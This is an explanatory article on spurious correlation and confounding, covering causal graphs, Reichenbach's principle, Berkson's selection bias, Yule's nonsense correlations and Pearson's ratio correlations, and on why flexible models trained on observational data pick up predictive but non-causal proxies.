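# Spurious correlation and confounding in data-driven science: why flexible models can recover false physical relations

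## Correlation, confounding and cause

A spurious correlation is a correlation between two quantities that does not come from either one causing the other. It often comes from confounding, in which a third variable, the confounder, influences both quantities and makes them move together. For example, the mercury in a barometer drops before a storm because a fall in atmospheric pressure causes both, so pushing the mercury down by hand would not cause a storm.

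Confounding is about as old a problem as regression in the social sciences. At the end of the nineteenth century, the statistician George Udny Yule fitted equations to English poor-law records to find out what made poverty rise or fall. *Linear Statistical Models for Causation*, a critical review of such work, raises the objection that the more efficient local administrations were both building poorhouses and reducing poverty. If so, efficiency was a confounder, and Yule's equations could not show how a change of policy would affect poverty.

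Many sciences now learn from data with flexible models, such as neural networks, which have enough adjustable parameters to fit almost any pattern linking inputs to outputs. Researchers train them on measurements of planets, plasmas, climates, materials and patients. Much of this data is observational, meaning that the investigator recorded the variables without setting any of them. A model trained on such data can predict new measurements well and still mislead anyone who reads it as an account of how the system works. It can contain a false physical relation, which is a dependence that someone reads off the model but that fails when someone changes the input.

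### A hidden variable and two measurements

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), which puts it between −1 and 1. A regression of Y on X finds the straight line that predicts Y from X with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the covariance divided by the variance of X. R² is the share of Y's variance that the line accounts for, and with a single input it equals the correlation squared.

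Now take a hidden variable Z and two measured ones:

$$X = Z + e_X, \qquad Y = 2Z + e_Y$$

Z and the two noise terms are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the equation for Y does not include X. For example, Z might be the temperature of a room, measured from its average, and X and Y the readings of two instruments that drift with heat, the second twice as fast as the first.

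An investigator who records X and Y but not Z will find that X has variance 1 + 1 = 2, Y has variance 4 + 1 = 5, and their covariance is 2. The slope of Y on X is therefore 2/2 = 1, the correlation is about 0.63, and R² is 0.4. Collecting more data only makes these estimates more precise.

The slope of 1 arises because X carries information about Z. Half of the variance in X comes from Z, so a reading of X = 3 suggests that Z is around 1.5, and a Z of 1.5 makes Y about 3. But moving the first instrument's needle to 3 by hand does not change the room's temperature, Z, so it has no effect on Y, which still averages 0.

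The regression line's average squared error is 3 when the investigator only observes X. If someone instead sets X without regard to Z, over the same spread of values as before, the error rises to 5 + 2 = 7. Guessing zero every time would do better, with an error of 5.

Confounding can also distort a real effect. If X truly influences Y, so that $Y = bX + 2Z + e_Y$, the fitted slope becomes b + 1. With b = −0.5, raising X lowers Y, but the fitted slope is +0.5. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Linear Models*, calls small systems of this kind a "microscope" for causal analysis, since a few lines of algebra are enough to expose each effect.

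### Causal graphs and the do notation

Ordinary equations don't show the direction of influence. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this with a disease x and a symptom y, where y = βx + u and u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. The same equation can be rearranged to x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom produced the disease. In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright added a diagram to the equations to show the direction. Its modern form is the causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. For example, X ← Z → Y means that Z directly influences both X and Y.

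The graph's assumptions lie mostly in its missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow asserts that there is no influence, while drawing one only allows for an influence that could turn out to be zero. Here the graph has no arrow from X to Y, so it asserts that X does not influence Y, which a table of X and Y values cannot show.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Pearl writes an intervention that sets X to x as do(X = x). Its consequences follow from replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving every other equation unchanged. This removes all arrows into X on the graph. The causal effect of X on Y is the change in Y that results from setting X to one value instead of another.

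So P(Y | X = x) describes Y among the cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) describes Y if someone made X equal x in every case. With a single confounder Z that takes separate values z, the two are:

$$P(Y \mid X=x) = \sum_z P(Y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the values of Z. The first uses P(z | x) and the second uses P(z). Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether they enrol or not. The employment rate of those who enrolled therefore reflects the motivation of enrollees, P(z | x), while the effect of enrolling everyone depends on the motivation of the whole population, P(z). In the two-instrument example, Y averages 2z at temperature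 z, whatever X is. Averaging 2z over the temperatures that occur with X = x gives x, and averaging it over all temperatures gives 0. The two formulas agree when X is independent of Z, which is the condition that randomising X creates.

To use the second formula, researchers must know which variable is the confounder, then measure it and average over it. Pearl argues that no purely statistical test can identify a confounder. One common definition counts any variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome, but a variable on the causal path between them also fits this definition and confounds nothing. *Causal inference*, a textbook chapter, reproduces four data sets by McGowan and colleagues (2024) that show how adjusting for the wrong variable can introduce error. In all four, the correlation is 0.7 and the slope is 1. The true effect is 0.5 in the data set with a confounder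 and 1 in the other three. Adding the third variable to the regression corrects the confounded estimate to 0.5, but when that variable is on the causal path, adding it changes a correct estimate of 1 to 0.

Deleting one equation and keeping the rest also assumes that the rest stay the same. Wang and colleagues call this autonomy and note that it can fail, for instance when giving a treatment changes how patients behave or how the outcome is recorded. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) makes the related point that a model's interventions predict nothing about the world until someone states which real actions they correspond to. Moving the first instrument's needle to x corresponds to do(X = x), but heating the room until the needle reaches x does not, because heating also changes Z, which in turn changes Y.

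### Reichenbach's principle

If X does not influence Y, a correlation between them still needs an explanation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard account of the possible explanations in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states that when two events occur together more often than their separate probabilities would imply, either one causes the other or an earlier event causes both. The common cause must also "screen off" the two events from each other, meaning that they are independent both among cases where it occurred and among cases where it did not.

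Reichenbach's example was a touring theatre company. Suppose the leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurant, the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The correlation disappears when we look only at the bad-food nights, because both are ill on 64% of them, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.8. Similarly, holding the room's temperature Z fixed removes the correlation between X and Y, because only independent noise remains.

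The common cause principle has known exceptions, or at least hard cases. Venetian sea levels and London bread prices have both risen for centuries, so they correlate over time with no evident common cause. The way cases are selected for a data set can also create correlations between unrelated things. Overlapping events correlate for logical reasons: a dart that lands in a small region of the board also lands in any larger region around it. If a 2 kg brick splits at a truly random point, one piece weighs 1.2 kg exactly when the other weighs 0.8 kg, and no earlier event determines where it splits. The most famous case is in quantum mechanics, where measurements on entangled particles correlate even when the particles are too far apart for a signal to pass between them. Theorems show that no common cause meeting certain conditions of locality and independence can explain these correlations.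 The encyclopedia entry does not count this as a strictly empirical refutation, since experiments cannot test those conditions directly. The principle remains a sensible working rule for studying instruments, patients and climates, provided that researchers first check for trends and selection effects.

The principle does not determine which of its options is correct. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the correlation between storks and human births in Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something like economic development might drive both, and observations of the two numbers alone fit all three explanations. The running example is ambiguous in the same way, because two other systems can produce the same data. In the first, X has a variance of 2 and Y = X + noise, with noise of variance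 3. In the second, Y has a variance of 5 and X = 0.4Y + noise, with noise of variance 1.2. Both systems produce variances of 2 and 5 and a covariance of 2, as the original does, and if all the distributions are normal, the data are statistically identical. But raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit in the first system and has no effect on Y in the second or in the original.

More data of the same kind, or more computing, cannot identify a causal effect when different effects would produce the same distribution of data. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) give a short proof in *Statistics in the Age of AI*. Suppose the effect is 0 in one possible world and 1 in another, but both worlds generate the same distribution of data. As the data grow, a method that works in both would have to give estimates close to 0 in the first and close to 1 in the second, with near certainty. No method can do this,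 because its estimates would have the same distribution in both worlds. The effect is identifiable only when the kind of data available and the stated assumptions leave one possible answer. Otherwise, researchers need an experiment, further evidence from outside the data set or a stronger assumption they are willing to defend.

### Three uses of a fitted relation

The line Y = X from the example could be used to predict Y under unchanged conditions, to predict Y after an intervention on X, or to state a law connecting the two. People often confuse these aims. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) found that researchers in economics, psychology and several other fields tend to assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. In machine learning, the more tempting mistake is to assume that a model that predicts well must also explain.

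A confounder does no harm to prediction under unchanged conditions, and it is the only reason X helps predict Y. The investigator can check the predictions by holding back some cases and counting the errors on them. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) observe in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that once someone has chosen the inputs and outputs, prediction needs no causal knowledge and an algorithm can do it alone.

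Confounding is harmful when the aim is to predict the result of an intervention, and testing on held-back cases does not reveal the problem, because nobody intervened in those either. Hernán and colleagues give the example of heart-failure patients, among whom an earlier hospital stay may predict death. This does not mean that refusing admissions would save lives. Less obvious versions of this mistake are easy to make. Sosa and Betancourt describe an AI system that, when asked who should receive a treatment, recommends the patients at highest risk, who are not necessarily those the treatment helps most. In some settings, prediction and causal inference are equivalent. Hernán and colleagues point out that this is true for a program learning the game of Go, which has the full rules and can try any move any number of times. In most of medicine and earth science, researchers have neither a full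 set of rules nor the ability to experiment without limit.

A law has to hold across environments, the different settings in which data arise. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, since the same physical mechanism produces it. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature is not stable in this way, because it depends on each country's mix of altitudes. The slope of 1 in the running example is also unstable. If the room's temperature varies more, so that Z has variance 4, the slope of Y on X becomes 8/5 = 1.6. If only the first instrument's noise increases, to variance 3, the slope falls to 0.5. The relation Y = 2Z + noise holds in both cases. A confounder can therefore also lead to a misstated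 law, with the wrong variable in the formula and a coefficient that depends on local conditions.

Knowing the effect of an intervention is less than knowing a law. A randomised trial can measure a drug's average effect without revealing its mechanism, and the average may differ in another population. Schölkopf and colleagues rank kinds of model by what they can be used for. A physical model, usually a set of differential equations, supports prediction, intervention and insight into the mechanism, but a person normally has to devise it. A purely statistical model supports only prediction under unchanged conditions, and it is the only kind they list, without qualification, as learnable from data.

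Even without confounding, the model that predicts best may not be the one closest to the truth. Shmueli splits a model's expected squared error into noise that no model can remove, the square of its bias (how far it is wrong on average) and the variance that comes from estimating it on a limited sample. Leaving out a real but weak cause can reduce the variance by more than it increases the squared bias, so a wrong model may predict better than the correct one when data are few or noisy.

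## How misleading correlations arise

Confounding is one of several reasons two quantities can correlate even though the supposed cause does not produce the supposed effect. Causation may run in the opposite direction, or the correlation may come from how the cases were selected, slow drift over time, the way the quantities were calculated, or chance. A larger data set reliably reduces only the correlations that arise by chance.

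### Reversed direction

If Y influences X, a regression of Y on X will still produce a slope, even though changing X would not affect Y. The correlation is not spurious, since one quantity does cause the other, but it is a mistake to treat X as the cause. This error has occurred with rain in a learned component of a climate model.

*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) describes a possible example of a misleading correlation from economics. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth was slower in countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of gross domestic product. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the finding. John Irons and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, objected that slow growth might be leading to high debt.

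Slow growth can raise a country's debt as a share of GDP. Suppose two countries each owe 80, produce 100 a year and borrow another 4 every year. If one grows by 5% a year, after five years it owes 100 and produces about 128, so its debt is 78% of GDP. If the other does not grow, it owes 100 and produces 100, which puts its debt above the 90% line even though debt had no effect on growth in either country. Nobody has shown that this explains Reinhart and Rogoff's result, which also failed to hold up when other economists tried to replicate it.

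Calude and Longo's other example is a 1992 survey of 56,000 students, in which those who drank more had lower grades. Alcohol may harm grades, but academic trouble may also lead students to drink. Knowing which came first would help, but a survey that records drinking and grades at the same time cannot show this.

### Selection

In 1946 the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson pointed out that two unrelated diseases can correlate among hospital patients. Suppose 10% of a town's 10,000 people have disease A and 10% have disease B, independently. Each disease sends half of the people who have it to hospital, and 20% of all residents go in for some other reason. A person with only disease A therefore stays out of hospital with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

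| | People in the town | Chance of admission | People in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| A only | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| B only | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 20% | 1,620 |

In the town, B is equally common among people with and without A, at 10%. In the hospital, 13% of patients with A also have B (80 of 620), compared with 25% of patients without A (540 of 2,160). This difference arises because a patient who doesn't have A must have come in for some other reason, and B is a common one. A doctor who studied only inpatients might wrongly conclude that A protects against B.

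On a causal graph this is A → H ← B, where H stands for being in hospital. Statisticians call H a collider because two arrows meet at it. Holding a collider fixed creates a correlation, unlike holding a confounder fixed, which removes one.

Restricting the data to inpatients holds H fixed, and adding a collider to a regression has a similar effect. Let X and Y be independent with variance 1, and let S = X + Y + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. Regressing Y on X alone correctly gives a slope of 0. If S is added as an input, the best prediction of Y becomes (S − X)/2, so the coefficient of X becomes −0.5. An analyst who adjusts for every available variable, hoping to catch all the confounders, can therefore introduce a false relation.

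### Shared trends

Yule's *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926) compares the yearly share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the yearly death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the period, and their correlation is 0.95. According to the usual formula, correlations in samples of 46 unrelated pairs have a standard deviation of 1/√46, or about 0.147. A correlation of 0.95 is more than six standard deviations from zero, and the odds against it would be many millions to one.

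Yule imagined an enthusiast who attributed both declines to the progress of science, which would then be their common cause. Yule himself considered the correlation "simply sheer nonsense". The formula gives the wrong answer because it applies to independent draws, and successive years are far from independent. The marriage share fell without a break for years at a time, so each new year added little information.

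To show how badly the formula can fail, Yule took two identical sine waves, one a quarter of a period behind the other. Their correlation over a full period is zero. Over a very short stretch, each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 if both are moving the same way and close to −1 if they are not. Yule calculated how the correlations would be distributed for randomly placed stretches of different lengths. For every length he plotted, from a tenth to nine-tenths of the period, the most common correlations were those furthest from the true value of zero.

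Economic records often resemble random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. A test at the 5% level should find a significant relation between unrelated series about 5% of the time, but it found one in about three-quarters of their 100 runs. They estimated that keeping the error rate at 5% would require a slope about 11 times its calculated standard error, instead of the usual 2.

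In a further set of simulations, adding inputs made spurious results more common. The regression looked significant in 76% of runs with one unrelated random walk as input and in 96% with five, and the average R² rose from 0.26 to 0.59. When Granger and Newbold used the step-by-step changes in the walks instead of their levels, between 2% and 10% of runs were significant, which is roughly the false-positive rate the test is designed to have.

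They also cite an earlier study that regressed British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income). After a correction for the number of inputs, R² was 0.99 using the levels of these series but −0.03 using their yearly changes, meaning that the inputs explained nothing in the second case.

The errors of a fit often reveal a problem. If each error is close to the one before, the regression has missed something that drifts. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures this. It is near 2 when successive errors are unrelated and near 0 when each is close to the one before. It was 0.59 for the British levels and 2.21 for the changes. Granger and Newbold recommended fitting both levels and changes and interpreting the results together, but they warned that taking changes does not solve every problem.

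### Shared terms

The statistician Karl Pearson introduced the term "spurious correlation" in 1897 for correlation between ratios that share a denominator, a narrower meaning than it has today. Even if x, y and z are unrelated, the ratios x/z and y/z will correlate, because both tend to be small when z is large.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Write x as its mean times (1 + ε<sub>x</sub>), where ε<sub>x</sub> is the relative deviation from the mean, and do the same for y and z. If the deviations are small, dividing by 1 + ε<sub>z</sub> is almost the same as subtracting ε<sub>z</sub>:

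$$\frac{x}{z} \approx \frac{m_x}{m_z}\,(1 + \varepsilon_x - \varepsilon_z), \qquad \frac{y}{z} \approx \frac{m_y}{m_z}\,(1 + \varepsilon_y - \varepsilon_z)$$

Here m stands for a mean. Let v be the standard deviation of each relative deviation, also known as the coefficient of variation. The deviations are independent, so the only thing that the two ratios have in common is ε<sub>z</sub>, and the covariance of ε<sub>x</sub> − ε<sub>z</sub> and ε<sub>y</sub> − ε<sub>z</sub> is v<sub>z</sub>². Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

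$$r \approx \frac{v_z^2}{\sqrt{(v_x^2 + v_z^2)(v_y^2 + v_z^2)}}$$

If all three relative spreads are equal, the correlation is v²/(2v²) = 0.5. If the relative spread of z is twice that of x and y, the correlation is 0.8.

Pearson was concerned with measurements of bones. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, Yule's textbook, describes measuring three human bones and grouping the measurements in threes at random, so that the bones in a group need not come from the same person. The ratios of two of the measurements to the third would still be correlated, probably at close to 0.5. An exercise in the book uses Pearson's data on skulls, in which the coefficients of variation are 3.89% for breadth, 3.50% for height and 3.24% for length. If these measurements are combined at random, the calculated correlation between breadth/length and height/length is about 0.43. Finding a correlation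 of 0.43 between these ratios in real skulls is therefore not evidence that breadth and height are related.

Products, like ratios, can create spurious correlations. Benson (1965), in *Spurious Correlation in Hydraulics and Hydrology*, warned that many relations in the literature on water flow arose because the same term appeared on both sides. For example, hydrologists often calculate a stream's sediment load by multiplying its discharge (the volume of water passing per second) by its sediment concentration, then plot the load against discharge. Even if concentration and discharge are unrelated, if their logarithms have equal variance, the logarithms of load and discharge will correlate at 0.71.

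The problem has not gone away. Kirkby, Bond and Holden (2021), in *Some examples of spurious correlation in the literature*, examined a series of papers on shallow flows over soil. The papers proposed a formula for the friction factor f, which describes the flow's resistance, and reported an exceptionally close fit to experiments. The inputs included the channel's slope s and the Froude number F, which compares the speed of the flow with the speed of waves on shallow water. But researchers don't measure f separately. They calculate it from the slope, speed and dimensions of the flow, and the definitions alone imply that

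$$f = \frac{8s}{F^2\,(1 + 2h/w)}$$

where h is the depth and w the width. For typical values, the proposed formula makes f vary roughly as s<sup>0.75</sup>/F<sup>1.74</sup>, which is not far from the s/F² in the definition. Kirkby and colleagues drew 100 sets of slope, depth, width-to-depth ratio and Reynolds number (another measure of the flow) at random, with no relation between them. The formula fitted these invented flows about as impressively as the real ones.

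A relation between variables that share a term can still be informative. Kirkby and colleagues accept that plotting sediment load against discharge is useful if concentration really does change with discharge. But researchers should compare the result with what unrelated numbers would give, which may be far from zero.

In a less straightforward case from astronomy, a shared term combines with selection. A telescope measures a source's flux f, the energy that arrives per unit area per second. Astronomers calculate the source's luminosity L, the energy it emits per second, using L = 4πd²f, where d is its distance. Astronomers who compare the radio and optical luminosities of quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies, therefore multiply both fluxes by the same d².

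Astronomers calculate a quasar's luminosity in each band by multiplying its flux by d², the square of its distance. This shared factor does not create a correlation on its own, because both fluxes contain a factor of 1/d² that cancels it. *Luminosity-Luminosity Correlations in Flux-Limited Multiwavelength Data* (Singal, Petrosian and colleagues, 2018) shows that a complete sample has no correlation if luminosities are independent of each other and of distance. But real surveys miss sources whose flux is too low, so the minimum detectable luminosity rises with d² in both bands. Faint quasars appear in the sample only if they are nearby, while the distant ones are luminous in both bands. Plotting one band's luminosity against the other's for the whole sample therefore produces a rising trend.

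The strength of the trend depends on how rare luminous sources are. Suppose sources fill flat space evenly and the number with luminosity L falls as L<sup>−δ</sup>. Under Singal and colleagues' formula, if δ is below 2.5, the average luminosity in one band rises in proportion to the luminosity in the other once the flux limits take effect. If δ is above 3.5, the average hardly changes, because a survey then finds few distant sources. Changes in the typical luminosity of quasars over cosmic history can add to the false correlation.

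Simulations confirm that the effect can be large. In *On The Relation Between the AGN Jet and Accretion Disk Emissions* (2014), simulated quasars had unrelated radio and optical luminosities that did not change over cosmic history. After the flux limits removed the faint quasars, radio luminosity appeared to grow as optical luminosity to the power 0.88 ± 0.03. A researcher could easily mistake this relation for a law about how quasars produce radio waves.

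The remedy is to compare sources at similar distances. The bias vanishes if all the sources have the same redshift, the stretching of light that astronomers use to judge distance (*The F-GAMMA program*, 2016). Singal and colleagues divided their simulated quasars into 20 groups by redshift. When they also allowed for the remaining differences in redshift within each group, the correlation was close to zero for unrelated luminosities and stayed high for related ones. As a rule of thumb, the bias may matter when the coefficient of variation of the luminosities is less than about five times that of the redshifts (*Assessing the Significance of Apparent Correlations Between Radio and Gamma-ray Blazar Fluxes*, 2012). In real quasars, selection seems to account for most but not all of the correlation between radio and optical luminosity, according to an earlier analysis that Singal and colleagues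 cite.

### Chance among many candidates

A test at the 5% level gives a false hit for an unrelated variable one time in 20. An investigator who tests 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome should therefore expect 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 false hits. If the tests are independent, the probability of getting none is about 5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. If the variables are also unrelated to each other, testing all 499,500 pairs of them would produce about 25,000 more false hits.

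False hits can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 variables are related to the outcome and that a test at the 5% level detects each of these with probability 0.8. It will find about 16 of them, along with about 49 of the 980 unrelated variables, so about three-quarters of the hits are false. Dividing the 5% level by the number of tests reduces the expected number of false hits among 1,000 unrelated variables from 50 to 0.05, but it also makes weak real relations harder to find. Alternatively, the investigator can retest the hits on new data, where only two or three of 50 false ones should pass.

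Calude and Longo make a broader argument against relying on correlations in large databases. They are responding to a 2008 *Wired* essay by Chris Anderson, then the magazine's editor, which claimed that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". Their argument uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which patterns must appear in any sufficiently large collection.

In the standard example, any party of six people must include either three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to each other. Any one guest either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three of them. Suppose the guest knows three. If any two of those three know each other, they and the guest form a trio of acquaintances. If no two do, the three are all strangers to each other. The same reasoning works with acquaintances and strangers swapped.

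Similar theorems hold for patterns of any chosen size. For example, every string of nine 0s and 1s contains three equal digits at equal spacing, although the eight-digit string 01100110 does not. Calude and Longo conclude that any large enough database, even one produced by coin tosses, must contain regularities of whatever kind the analyst looks for. They define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. Almost all long strings are random, meaning that no program can compress them much, so they argue that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious.

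The theorems are sound, but their relevance to real data is limited. First, the patterns they guarantee may require enormous databases. For ten equal digits at equal spacing, even a conjectured bound far below the proven one is 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup> digits. *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), which repeats the argument, concedes that the required size is "truly 'huge'". Second, scientific measurements are not a random sample of all possible strings, because physical processes generate them. Many such records compress well for that reason. Finally, a pattern somewhere in a database is different from a correlation between two chosen variables across all the cases. If the variables are unrelated and the cases independent, that correlation shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate.

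Pawliuk and Waddell (2017), in *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, use a theorem about trios like those at the party to count how many patterns are unavoidable. In a large group, at least about a quarter of all trios must consist entirely of acquaintances or entirely of strangers. If coin tosses decided who knew whom, the expected share would also be a quarter, since 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. A share well above a quarter may therefore be meaningful.

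Pawliuk and Waddell examined 16 votes by the 435 members of the 1984 US Congress, classing two members as similar if they differed on no more than a chosen number of votes. Among Republicans, the share of trios that were all similar or all dissimilar never fell below 46%, whatever the cut-off. Such trios are common even in random data when the cut-off makes most pairs similar or most pairs dissimilar, but this does not easily explain a minimum of 46% across every cut-off. Large data sets contain unavoidable patterns, but an analyst can still look for patterns beyond them.

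### What more data can fix

Collecting more independent cases shrinks chance correlations. The typical correlation between two unrelated variables is about 1/√n in n cases, or 0.1 with 100 cases and 0.01 with 10,000. The number of unrelated variables that pass a 5% test stays the same, but their correlations are much weaker. Adding variables has the opposite effect, because it gives the investigator more chances to find a false hit.

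Like confounding, reversed causation, selection and shared terms produce misleading correlations that more data do not correct. With ten times as many patients from Berkson's hospital, B would still affect 13% of those with A and 25% of those without. Randomly combining the measurements of more skulls would still give a correlation of 0.43 between Pearson's ratios, with less uncertainty. A bigger survey of quasars with the same flux limits would show the same false trend with smaller error bars.

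Collecting more data does not always remove a spurious correlation between records over time. Yule thought that a much longer record would remove the correlation between marriages and deaths, and this is true of his sine waves once the record covers whole periods. Measuring every month instead of every year would not help, because the data would still cover the same stretch of history. For random walks, even a longer record does not help. A long walk looks like a short one drawn on a larger scale, so correlations between independent walks stay just as large on average. Meanwhile, the correlation needed to pass the usual test falls from about 0.28 with 50 points to about 0.03 with 5,000, so two unrelated walks are more likely to look significantly related the longer they run. Estima notes in the manual for its statistical software RATS that the test statistic does not converge to zero as the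 sample grows.

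## Why a flexible model relies on variables that are not causes

Training a model means searching for the parameter values that make its predictions most accurate on past cases. This search favours any variable that lowers the error, whether or not it is a cause. A proxy, which predicts the outcome because it tracks something else, may lower the error more than a real cause does.

### What minimising squared error produces

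Let X stand for all of a model's inputs together, and let m(x) be the average of Y among cases where X = x. For any prediction function f, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$E[(Y - f(X))^2] = E[(Y - m(X))^2] + E[(m(X) - f(X))^2]$$

The error Y − f(X) is the sum of Y − m(X) and m(X) − f(X). Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because, at each value of X, the deviations of Y from its own average cancel out. Of the two squares, only that of m(X) − f(X) depends on f, and it is zero when f = m. The function with the smallest average squared error is therefore m, the average of Y given the inputs. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) note in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that a similar result holds for cross-entropy, a common measure of error for models that assign probabilities to categories.

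This derivation uses only the joint distribution of X and Y, so the result is the same whether the inputs cause Y, result from it or share a cause with it. Adding an input can never raise the smallest achievable error, because f need not depend on that input, and it lowers the error if the input gives any further information about the average of Y. A straight-line model may be too rigid to match m, but a flexible model can come very close, so it can make fuller use of all informative inputs, including proxies.

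### A by-product that predicts better than the cause

Consider a chain in which X<sub>1</sub> causes Y and Y causes X<sub>2</sub>:

$$Y = X_1 + e_1, \qquad X_2 = Y + e_2$$

The noise terms are independent and normal, with variance 1 for e<sub>1</sub> and 0.25 for e<sub>2</sub>. For example, X<sub>1</sub> might be rainfall, Y soil wetness and X<sub>2</sub> the reading of a moisture probe, all measured as deviations from their averages in suitable units. The probe's reading depends on the wetness but does not affect it.

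As an estimate of Y, X<sub>1</sub> has an error variance of 1 and X<sub>2</sub> has one of 0.25. The best combination weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its error variance. The precisions are 1 and 4, so the best predictor is

$$\hat{Y} = 0.2\,X_1 + 0.8\,X_2$$

The prediction error is 0.8e<sub>2</sub> − 0.2e<sub>1</sub>, which has a variance of 0.64 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.2. Predicting from rainfall alone gives an error variance of 1, five times as large.

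Anyone who read this predictor as a law would conclude that raising the probe's reading by one unit makes the soil 0.8 units wetter, when changing the reading has no effect on the soil. They would also conclude that one more unit of rain makes the soil 0.2 units wetter, when it makes it one unit wetter. The prediction still responds correctly to extra rain, because the probe's reading also rises by one unit and 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. So a predictor can correctly predict the result of changing the real cause even though its coefficients misstate every effect.

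The model fails when someone interferes with the probe. Suppose X<sub>1</sub> has variance 1, which gives Y a variance of 2 and X<sub>2</sub> a variance of 2.25. If someone then sets X<sub>2</sub> at random, with the same variance, the prediction error becomes 0.8X<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>1</sub> − 0.8X<sub>2</sub>, which has variance 0.64 + 1 + 0.64 × 2.25 = 3.08.

| Predictor | Error variance with the probe left alone | Error variance with the probe set at random |
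|---|---|---|
| 0.2X<sub>1</sub> + 0.8X<sub>2</sub> | 0.2 | 3.08 |
| X<sub>1</sub> alone | 1 | 1 |
| Always guessing the average | 2 | 2 |

Arjovsky and colleagues use a similar chain, which *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) traces to Sewall Wright's 1921 work. In their version, X<sub>1</sub> and the noise in Y both have variance σ², and the noise in X<sub>2</sub> has variance 1. The best weight on X<sub>2</sub> is then σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 0.95 in one where it is 20. A regression on X<sub>1</sub> alone gives a slope of 1 in both environments. Methods that learn from several environments search for relations that are stable in this way.

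### Larger samples and held-out tests

With n cases, the standard error of the coefficient of X<sub>2</sub> is 0.4/√n. An investigator with 100 cases would estimate the coefficient as 0.8, give or take 0.04, and one with 10,000 cases as 0.8, give or take 0.004. The causal effect is zero, so the larger sample only increases confidence in the wrong number. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that even with unlimited data, the function with the smallest possible error on data from one source can be almost perfect there and fail on data from elsewhere.

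Investigators usually check a model on held-out cases, which they set aside at random before training. Nobody interfered with the probe in those cases either, so the test would give the error variances in the first column of the table, about 0.2 for the predictor that relies on the probe and 1 for the predictor that uses only the cause. An investigator who chose between them by this test would pick the one that fails under intervention. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a guarantee of average performance on future data from the same distribution. The test guarantees nothing about data from other distributions, including those that an intervention creates.

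Shuffling data can remove evidence that a model relies on variables that are not causes. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets had similar writers. This made the two sets comparable but discarded information about which patterns hold across writers.

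Tests of fit in physics have the same limit. In *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of machine learning in particle physics and astronomy, Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can pass every available goodness-of-fit test while producing the right distributions through the wrong process. They count such a model as misspecified, even though no observational test would show that it is.

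Data from a new source provide a harder test. Models that are more accurate on their original source are usually also more accurate on the new one, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that this pattern can come from averaging over very different cases. They trained 1,800 models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, using four collections of images, and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on the original collections had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the whole new collection. On a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 new images, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the original collections tended to be less accurate on that subset.

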